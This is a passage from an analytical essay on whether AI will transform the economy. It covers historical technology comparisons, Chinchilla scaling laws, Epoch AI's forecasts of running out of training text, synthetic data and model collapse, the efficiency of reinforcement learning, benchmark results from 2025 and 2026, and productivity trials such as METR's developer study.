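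Nuclear power is a good example of a technology that fell short of its backers' expectations. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors to be operating in the country by 2000, but just over 100 were. They produce a useful share of America's electricity, but not the cheap and abundant power that supporters had promised. Britain and France paid to develop the supersonic airliner Concorde, and only 14 entered airline service. Iridium spent about $5 billion on a satellite telephone network, went bankrupt in 1999 within a year of starting service, and was sold for $25 million. Meta's virtual-reality division lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2024. The expert systems of the 1980s also fell short of expectations.

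Investors lost heavily on most of these, and also on the railways of the 1840s and on fibre. Heavy early losses are common in both groups, so they count only slightly against the forecast, and they don't count in its favour.

Trends in cost are a better guide to whether a technology will transform the economy. Steam power became about 60% cheaper between 1830 and 1870, and computing power became cheaper for decades, while American nuclear reactors became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience. AI resembles steam and computing, since the price of a given level of performance has been falling very quickly. But falling costs are not enough, since quartz watches became extremely cheap in the 1980s without noticeably raising economic growth.

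### Chips, software and the length of the wait

Even if AI does succeed, it may leave less behind for a second set of owners, because chips don't last as long as track or fibre. But AI could spread faster than electric motors did. Much of the 40-year wait for electrification came from factory owners waiting for old buildings to wear out and for power stations to reach them, whereas an office with computers and an internet connection can start using a language model the same day. Offices still have to work out how to rearrange jobs around it, which was also slow with electricity and computers. My guess is that 40 years is too long an estimate for AI, but hardly anyone has measured how much of the earlier delay was physical and how much came from rearranging jobs.

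The time between a technology's introduction and its main effect on productivity has been getting shorter. It was about 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 25 for computers, counting from the first microprocessor, though three cases are too few to show that the pattern will continue. If AI took as long as computers, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, its main effect on productivity would arrive in the late 2040s. That is within a few decades, but far too late for forecasts of a transformation by 2030.

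Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think that even 25 years is too long. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, argued that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using language models within a couple of years, often without waiting for their employers. The group also expects AI to speed up its own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI system might plan a new factory layout, write the software and train the staff, none of which an electric motor could do.

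The two sides later published a joint statement in *Asterisk* and agreed on a good deal. Both expected AI to remain a normal technology until someone builds systems that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. They also agreed that such systems would not be normal technology if they were built and adopted soon. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen, and the history of railways and motors offers little evidence on that question.

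In the estimates by Crafts and by Oliner and Sichel, no technology added as much as two percentage points a year to growth, even at its peak. That is far short of the 6.8% a year needed for industrialisation within 30 years, let alone explosive growth. Electricity took 40 years to pay off and never produced growth of that kind, so citing it to excuse AI's early losses does not support a forecast of it. Forecasters who expect more have to argue that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can do the research and the reorganising itself.

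## How much human-written text is left to train on

AI that could do research and reorganise businesses by itself would have to be much more capable than the models on sale in 2026. Critics doubt that there is enough human-written text left to train such models. How much a shortage would matter depends on how much text exists and what a model gains from more of it.

### How error depends on model size and data

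Training adjusts a language model to make it better at predicting the next token in a piece of text. The model's error, or "loss", is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have an error of 0.69. At 18%, the error would be about 1.7.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their errors:

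error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The fitted value is 1.69.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
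- B/Dᵇ is the extra error that comes from limited data, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × N × D in total. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer who doubles the parameters must therefore halve the tokens. Making the model 1% larger cuts the size term by about 0.34%, while using 1% less data raises the data term by about 0.28%. The split is best when the fall in one term equals the rise in the other. Because those percentages are close, the two terms are then of similar size, and they stay that way only if parameters and tokens grow at about the same rate. A developer with 100 times the computing power should use roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text.

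*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same result, that near-equal exponents keep the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant. The usual rule of thumb is still about 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Developers used much less text than that before 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann's team tested its advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Gopher. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. This result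 gave developers good reason to look for much more text.

### What twenty times as much text is worth

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and a leading estimate of all usable public text is 300 trillion tokens. At 15 trillion tokens, the data term is 410.7 ÷ (15 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.084. At 300 trillion it is about 0.036, so twenty times as much text lowers the error by about 0.048.

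Larger models can't fully make up for missing text. According to the formula, a model with infinitely many parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have an error of 1.774. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens would do slightly better, at 1.760.

But these constants are doubtful. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The new fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and b = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors confirmed. The published value of b had also been rounded down from 0.2849. The rounding alone raises the data term at 15 trillion tokens from 0.072 to 0.084. With the refitted constants, the data term falls from 0.032 at 15 trillion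 tokens to 0.011 at 300 trillion. The gain from the extra text is then 0.021, less than half the original figure.

The new fit also implies that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, which matches Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The old constants implied about 70.

Under both versions of the formula, the small gain from moving to 300 trillion tokens equals a little over 80% of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. That would be a clear improvement, but hardly enough by itself to make a chatbot capable of a scientist's work. The comparison is rough because abilities don't improve in proportion to the fall in error. It also extends the formula to about 600 times the largest amount of text used in the original experiments, which was about 500 billion tokens.

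### How Epoch AI estimated the stock of text

The best-known forecast of when text will run out comes from Epoch AI, a research institute. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found that well-regarded training sets consisted mostly of books, scientific papers, news, computer code and filtered web pages. It estimated how much text existed in digitised books, public code and scientific papers, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a good training set. That gave about 9 trillion words of high-quality text. The paper forecast that a single training run would use that much by about 2024, and almost certainly before 2027. Lower-quality text would last until at least 2030.

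The same group revised the forecast in 2024 and counted web text very differently. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, held about 130 trillion tokens. The indexed web (the pages search engines can find) held about 510 trillion, and the whole web about 3,100 trillion.

Much of this is spam, menus and other text of little use for training. The researchers assumed that developers would keep 10% to 40% of web text after filtering, which leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens of the indexed web. Models can also learn from the same text several times, and the researchers assumed this increases the stock two- to fivefold. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives roughly 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI gives this range as its 90% confidence interval, with a central estimate of 300 trillion.

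In the older forecast, high-quality text came to only about 10 trillion tokens. Two findings published in 2023 raised the estimate: carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than collections of books and papers, and repeating text a few times does little harm. The first finding matters because there are far more web pages than books and papers.

Llama 3's training set was already bigger than that in 2024, so the first forecast was about right on how quickly demand for text would grow. But it underestimated how much text was good enough to use. The amount of usable text depends on filtering methods as well as on how much people write, so the figure of 300 trillion could prove just as wrong, in either direction.

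### When training sets would reach the limit

Villalobos and colleagues found that the largest training sets were growing about 2.4-fold a year, but Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, told Semafor in April 2024 that the amount of data on the internet was increasing by about 7% a year.

The revised forecast averages two projections. One extends the past growth of training sets, and the other uses expected growth in computing power to estimate how much text a well-balanced model would need. Together they give a median date of 2028, when one training run would use around 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations.

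Developers often train small models on much more text than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining, because small models are cheaper to run. With the same computing power, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold makes the model √5 (about 2.2) times smaller and requires 2.2 times as much text. Raising the ratio 100-fold requires ten times as much text. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the recommended ratio.

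| Forecast | Usable text | When one training run would use it all |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | about 10 trillion tokens | about 2024 |
| 2024, best balance of size and data | about 300 trillion tokens | median 2028; 80% interval 2026–2032 |
| 2024, overtraining by 5 times | the same | 2027 |
| 2024, overtraining by 100 times | the same | 2025 |

Because training sets are growing so fast, even a large error in the estimated stock of usable text makes little difference to when it would run out. If there were half as much usable text, it would run out less than ten months sooner. A tenfold error would move the date by about two and a half years.

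### The size of training sets in 2026

| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

The figures for Kimi K2 and GLM-5 come from a list of models in *CypherTurn* (2026). DeepSeek gives "more than 32T" tokens for both of its V4 models, and The Decoder reports 33 trillion for the Pro version, which is among the largest figures any developer has published.

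Published training sets have recently grown much more slowly than Epoch's forecast assumed. They grew fiftyfold between GPT-3 and Llama 3, but only a little more than doubled in the next two years. If they had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached about 86 trillion by the spring of 2026. If they keep growing at their recent pace of nearly 50% a year, they won't reach 300 trillion until about the end of 2031.

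This slowdown could mean that the shortage is further away than Epoch expected, or that developers are already struggling to find text worth adding. Published figures can't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI and Google have not reported the size of the training sets for some of their largest models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and their more recent sets may be much larger than DeepSeek's.

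Developers who publish the size of a training set rarely explain what is in it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models that anyone can download. It found adequate information on the amount of data for 37, but on the mix of subject areas for only three. Meta listed the sources of Llama 1's training data and how much came from each, but stopped giving that breakdown for later versions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a 33-trillion-token training set is new human writing and how much is repeated or written by other models.

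*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a newer and far lower estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, with training sets already approaching that limit. This is about the same as Epoch's 2022 figure and less than a third of what DeepSeek used. It makes sense only as an estimate of the very best text, without the filtered web pages and repetition that account for most of Epoch's 300 trillion. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) treats the best public text as already exhausted, but it cites earlier work for this and does not measure the stock itself.

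### Text that developers may not be allowed to use

Epoch's 300 trillion tokens are publicly readable text, including text that owners don't allow AI developers to copy. Many website owners now object to this copying and list the programs they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt, though developers can ignore it. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers at the Data Provenance Initiative examined these files for C4, a widely used collection of web text. They found that within a year, owners had fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI developers' programs by default on new customers' sites.

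If restrictions removed 28% of the 300 trillion tokens, developers would reach the limit only four or five months sooner at Epoch's assumed growth rate. Quality could suffer more than quantity, because the owners of the best sources have been the quickest to restrict access.

Developers can pay for permission instead. Fortune (2024) reported that they were already buying access to Reddit's forums and to news articles. Google's agreement with Reddit reportedly cost about $60 million a year, a tiny fraction of what Google spends on data centres.

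In 2025, two American court rulings partly supported AI developers, though neither binds other courts. In June, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over about half a million pirated books. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same district decided a similar case in Meta's favour because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

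The half a million books in the settlement contain roughly 50 billion tokens, assuming about 100,000 tokens a book. That is 0.3% of Llama 3's training set, so losing the right to use books would barely reduce the supply of text. A ruling against copying web pages would reduce it far more, because most of the text comes from the web.

Private text could increase the supply, but developers would have trouble using it. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding both to the indexed web would delay the limit by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously breach users' privacy, and competing companies control the collections.

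Paying people to write more is possible in principle. The researchers calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars, comparable to what the four large cloud companies spent on data centres and equipment in 2025.

### "Peak data" and what the projection implies

The popular form of this objection comes from a talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver on 13 December 2024. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. His reason was that computing power keeps growing while there is only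 one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the industry had reached "peak data".

Sutskever also thought that existing data could take AI further and that developers would move to other ways of training, according to Low (2024). People who quote him as predicting that AI will stop improving leave this out. The comparison with fuel is also misleading in one respect, because training doesn't use text up. Each new model can learn from the same text as the last one, but developers lose the opportunity to give it far more text than its predecessor had.

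OpenAI's next releases seemed to support him. GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many people. GPT-5 followed that summer without the usual hundredfold increase in scale, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A shortage of text could explain the change, but OpenAI may instead have found that computing power was more useful elsewhere.

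A developer that had used all the public text could still make its models larger. Epoch AI estimates, in a simplified calculation that fixes training data at 300 trillion tokens, that this could add at most the equivalent of about 100 times more computing power. Progress from size alone would then level off.

The projection therefore implies a limit on improving models by training them on ever more public human writing. Its 80% interval for reaching that limit runs from 2026 to 2032, and the slow growth of published training sets suggests a date towards the end of that range. A forecast of transformative AI that depends on this method continuing for decades is not credible. Villalobos and colleagues, however, thought developers would probably overcome the shortage by using text more efficiently and by training models on other kinds of data and on model-written text.

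## Whether models can improve without more human text

A developer that has used most of the public text can train on it again, add model-written text, or reward a model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. The developer can also let a trained model compute for longer before answering. Developers were using all these methods by 2026, so the models they released that year are a partial test of whether progress depends on new human writing.

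### Several passes over the same text

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how much a model improves when trained repeatedly on the same text. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on a single pass through 178 billion tokens, and another of the same size on four passes through 44 billion tokens. The 44-billion-token model's error was only 0.5% higher.

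The team fitted a formula to its results:

equivalent new text = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. A repeated token loses about a fifteenth of its remaining value with each pass.

| Passes over the text | Computing power, compared with one pass | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2.0 times |
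| 4 | 4 times | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 16 times | 10.5 times |
| no limit | no limit | 16 times |

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens already includes a two- to fivefold increase from repeating data. Sixteen passes through the data would increase the total by a further factor of about two to five. That would postpone the limit by two to four years if training sets grow by 50% a year, as published ones have recently, but by only one or two years at the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch assumed.

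Repetition can also do harm, which this formula cannot represent. A model that sees the same sentences too often begins to memorise them and gets worse at predicting new ones. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) tested this on models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text, but later passes were worth less. In about a quarter of the cases they could compare, the model ended up with a higher error than one trained on the text only once.

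The harm from repeating text depended on the ratio of extra passes to distinct tokens per parameter. By the fitted formula, the penalty for repeating the same text is about twelve times as large for a model ten times the size. A developer with a fixed stock of text therefore cannot keep improving its models by making them larger and repeating the text more often. Repetition does the least harm to small models trained on a lot of text. At the 200 tokens per parameter that Meta used for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, repeated tokens would keep at least half their value, on average, for nine or ten passes. But that Llama model is about 200 times as large as any in the experiment behind the formula.

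*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer should train models when computing power is plentiful but text is not. The researchers used only 200 million tokens of text. They set weight decay, which keeps parameters small and makes memorising harder, to 30 times its normal level. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, combined in this way, did as well as the usual method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimated that this factor would reach 5.17 with unlimited computing power.

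Saving text this way takes far more computing power. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens call for a model with 10 million parameters, and the five models together have 700 times as many. If each makes 16 passes through the text, training them takes about 11,000 times as much computing power as one pass with a model of the recommended size. Kim and colleagues put growth in computing power for pre-training at fourfold a year, so an increase of this size would take nearly seven years. Developers could get part of the benefit with less computing power, since a single 1.4-billion-parameter model with heavy weight decay did as well as the usual recipe did with about twice as much text. The largest text collection in these experiments was 1.6 billion tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's.

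Other model designs may learn more from repeated text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn by filling in missing words instead of always predicting the next one. It finds that diffusion models do better when text is scarce.

### Text written by models

Models can write as much text as a budget allows, but that text leaves out some rare topics. Suppose one in 1,000 human-written sentences mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mention the disease. If none do, a second model trained only on those sentences would never learn that the disease exists, and neither would any later model trained only on the second model's output.

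Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated losses of this kind in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated this for several generations. The later models made more and more errors. One in the ninth generation continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits in different colours. When the team kept 10% of the original text in each generation, the damage was much smaller. Researchers call the effect model collapse, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

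In the worst case, each generation of models trained only on text from the previous one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead added each generation's output to the original human text and all the earlier output, and the models no longer collapsed. Fitting a straight line to noisy data shows why. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten times as much as one. If the data accumulate, the second generation adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

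Accumulation is also more realistic for the web, because new pages don't delete old ones and developers can keep archives from before chatbots became common. But a model can avoid collapse without improving. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained only on the real data, because it has learned from too much synthetic text.

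Carefully mixing human text with model output can improve a model. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on human text and the output of another model of the same size, and the new model did better than the one that had written the extra text. They also trained a model of that size on human text and the output of eight averaged models, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. But both methods get more out of the original 200 million tokens, and a model's unchecked output can't supply facts missing from its training data.

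By 2026, developers routinely trained models on data written by models. Epoch AI's researchers judged in June that AI systems already led the work of generating training data at the top developers, according to the data-visualisation site Globaia, though Epoch calls its ratings best guesses. Model-written data is most useful when something outside the model can separate good output from bad.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

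Reinforcement learning can train a model on its own attempts at problems when a program can check the results. In maths, the model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. In programming, the checker runs the code against a set of tests. Nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy. The developer still needs problems, reliable checkers and a model that can already solve some of the problems, which in practice means one that first learned from human text.

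Models trained in this way are called reasoning models because they write out long chains of working before they answer. They tend to do better when they can write more or make several attempts. This extra computation needs no training data, but someone has to pay for it each time the model answers a question, whereas a developer pays only once to train a model.

Toby Ord thinks these are inefficient ways to make progress. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. If it succeeds half the time, each result carries one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, each result carries 0.08 bits on average. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates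 that moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts what a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord tested the idea on OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models. A gain that required 100 times as much computation per answer typically required 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The online version, *How well does RL scale*, also gives a rougher estimate. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training than the one before, and matching one of those steps would take about 1,000 times as much computation per answer or a million times as much reinforcement learning.

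Developers could afford huge increases in reinforcement learning at first because they had spent so little on it. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pre-training and $100,000 on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning spending a thousandfold only doubles the total, to about $200 million. Another thousandfold increase would bring reinforcement learning spending to $100 billion.

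Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Ord's calculation of the information a model gains per attempt also depends on how the developer grades the work, because a checker that marks individual steps would teach the model more than one that marks only the final answer.

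Prices in 2026 partly supported each side. In June, running a set of ten benchmarks on Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much as on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, for a score only 5.7% higher, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and it scored 5.2 points higher than September's GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A level of performance can therefore be expensive when a model first reaches it and much cheaper within months. Falling prices help customers, but they don't show that the next record score will be affordable.

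### The record of 2025 and 2026

Models released in 2025 and 2026 are much better than those of 2024 on three well-known measures, which suggests that a shortage of human text has not yet stopped progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, on a scale that sets GPT-5 at 150. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve essentially all of them.

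| Measure | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 122 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | below 10% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
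| ARC-AGI-3, standard test | record until July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard test | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard test | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The index scores come from Globaia's copy of Epoch's data. The first two FrontierMath scores are from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the third is from ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. The two earlier ARC-AGI-3 scores are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the latest is from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

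The index rose by about 12 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 19 points a year between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. Part of the second rise was a jump in November 2026 that may not be repeated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of the four measures it examined, a coding test that allows only five attempts to submit working code. This may be because recent gains depend on letting models make many attempts.

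METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It roughly estimated that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It saw no sign that data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident of this.

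This is the most direct evidence on whether a leading developer is short of data. But outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration also depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing one sudden step followed by the old pace. Globaia reports that METR's figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

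An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of spending on computing. By November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic, though the forecast also covered 2027.

A shortage of text has therefore not yet halted progress. It is harder to judge whether progress will continue after the text runs out, because developers were still adding text. Judging by published training sets, though, they were adding it more slowly than before, while scores kept rising at least as fast. That suggests other methods now produce some of the improvement, but not that they could sustain it alone for decades.

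### Work that is hard to check

The sceptics' best remaining argument is that benchmark scores could rise quickly while ability at work that a program can't check rises slowly. Most benchmark questions have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning trains models on that kind of question. METR warns that its own index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

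Results from a private set of puzzle games called Witness fit this argument. Claude Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public before Anthropic developed Opus 5. Opus 5 worked out the rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who created the test, thinks training on similar puzzles would produce this pattern, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

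Critics also object to the 99.9% score that OpenAI advertised for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The model reached that score with software that kept its reasoning from one move to the next, whereas the standard test deletes that reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said even a perfect score in closed, predictable puzzles would not prove general intelligence.

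Defenders can point to gains on tests that look more like work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the model's robot skills extend to tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. If that is right, models are improving at more than the skills developers train directly.

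People can also make professional work easier to check. One legal benchmark gives the model a detailed brief and a set of documents, and passes the work only if it meets every requirement. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. But experts have to write the briefs, and the grader can reward only what they thought to include. A company may need years to find out whether a strategy was right, and it can't repeat those years thousands of times to train a model.

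Models also have a gap in learning on the job. A new employee gets better at a job over months, whereas using a language model normally leaves its parameters unchanged. Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly and reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that they struggle to learn from experience. GPT-6 Astra scored far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which suggests that part of the problem may be solvable without retraining. However, that covers a single game, not months of work.

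Customers may not value a model that scores well on work-like tests, as GPT-6.2's reportedly poor reception suggests. OpenAI's comparisons for GPT-6.2 Astra were also somewhat uneven. Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam covered all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's left out nine, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

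## What trials, company records and national statistics show about productivity

A model can score well on tests without helping anyone get more work done. For AI to raise a country's output, the people who use it must finish tasks faster or better, their employers must turn the time saved into more goods and services, and enough employers must do this to affect national totals. Researchers have measured the gains for individual tasks, companies and whole economies, and the gains are much smaller for economies than for tasks.

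### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies a large American software company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant. The assistant ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and suggested replies during each chat, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Most agents started using it in late 2020 and early 2021. Trainers could take only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team often started in different months. This let the researchers compare each agent's change in output with that of colleagues who did not yet have the assistant.

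The data cover 5,172 agents and three million chats. Before they got the assistant, the agents who received it resolved 1.97 problems an hour. The assistant raised that by 0.30, or 15%. A simpler comparison gives 24%, partly because these agents were already faster than the others. The gain came from finishing chats sooner and handling more of them at once. Customers were about as satisfied as before, and the share of problems solved barely changed.

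Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more problems an hour. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. When the assistant was down, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they had it, so they had apparently learned from it.

Managers chose who would start first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The company also ran a randomised pilot with about 50 agents and the results were similar, but the researchers had no data on who was in its control group.

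Results were less favourable at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment there, found that AI improved customer service agents' conversations but not how well they resolved customers' problems. It also disrupted the work of the best agents.

### Experienced programmers

In a randomised trial by METR, software developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 models.

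In the trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists forecast a 39% cut and machine-learning experts a 38% cut.

The result covers a few experts working on large, mature projects with tools from early 2025, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. If others did the same, the trial left out some of the work that AI helps with most.

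That problem became much worse when METR repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). But many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It concluded that the true gain was probably larger than these estimates, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much larger.

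The gap between what participants believed and what the first trial measured is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. METR (2026) warned in its survey of AI use that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

### From lines of code to finished software

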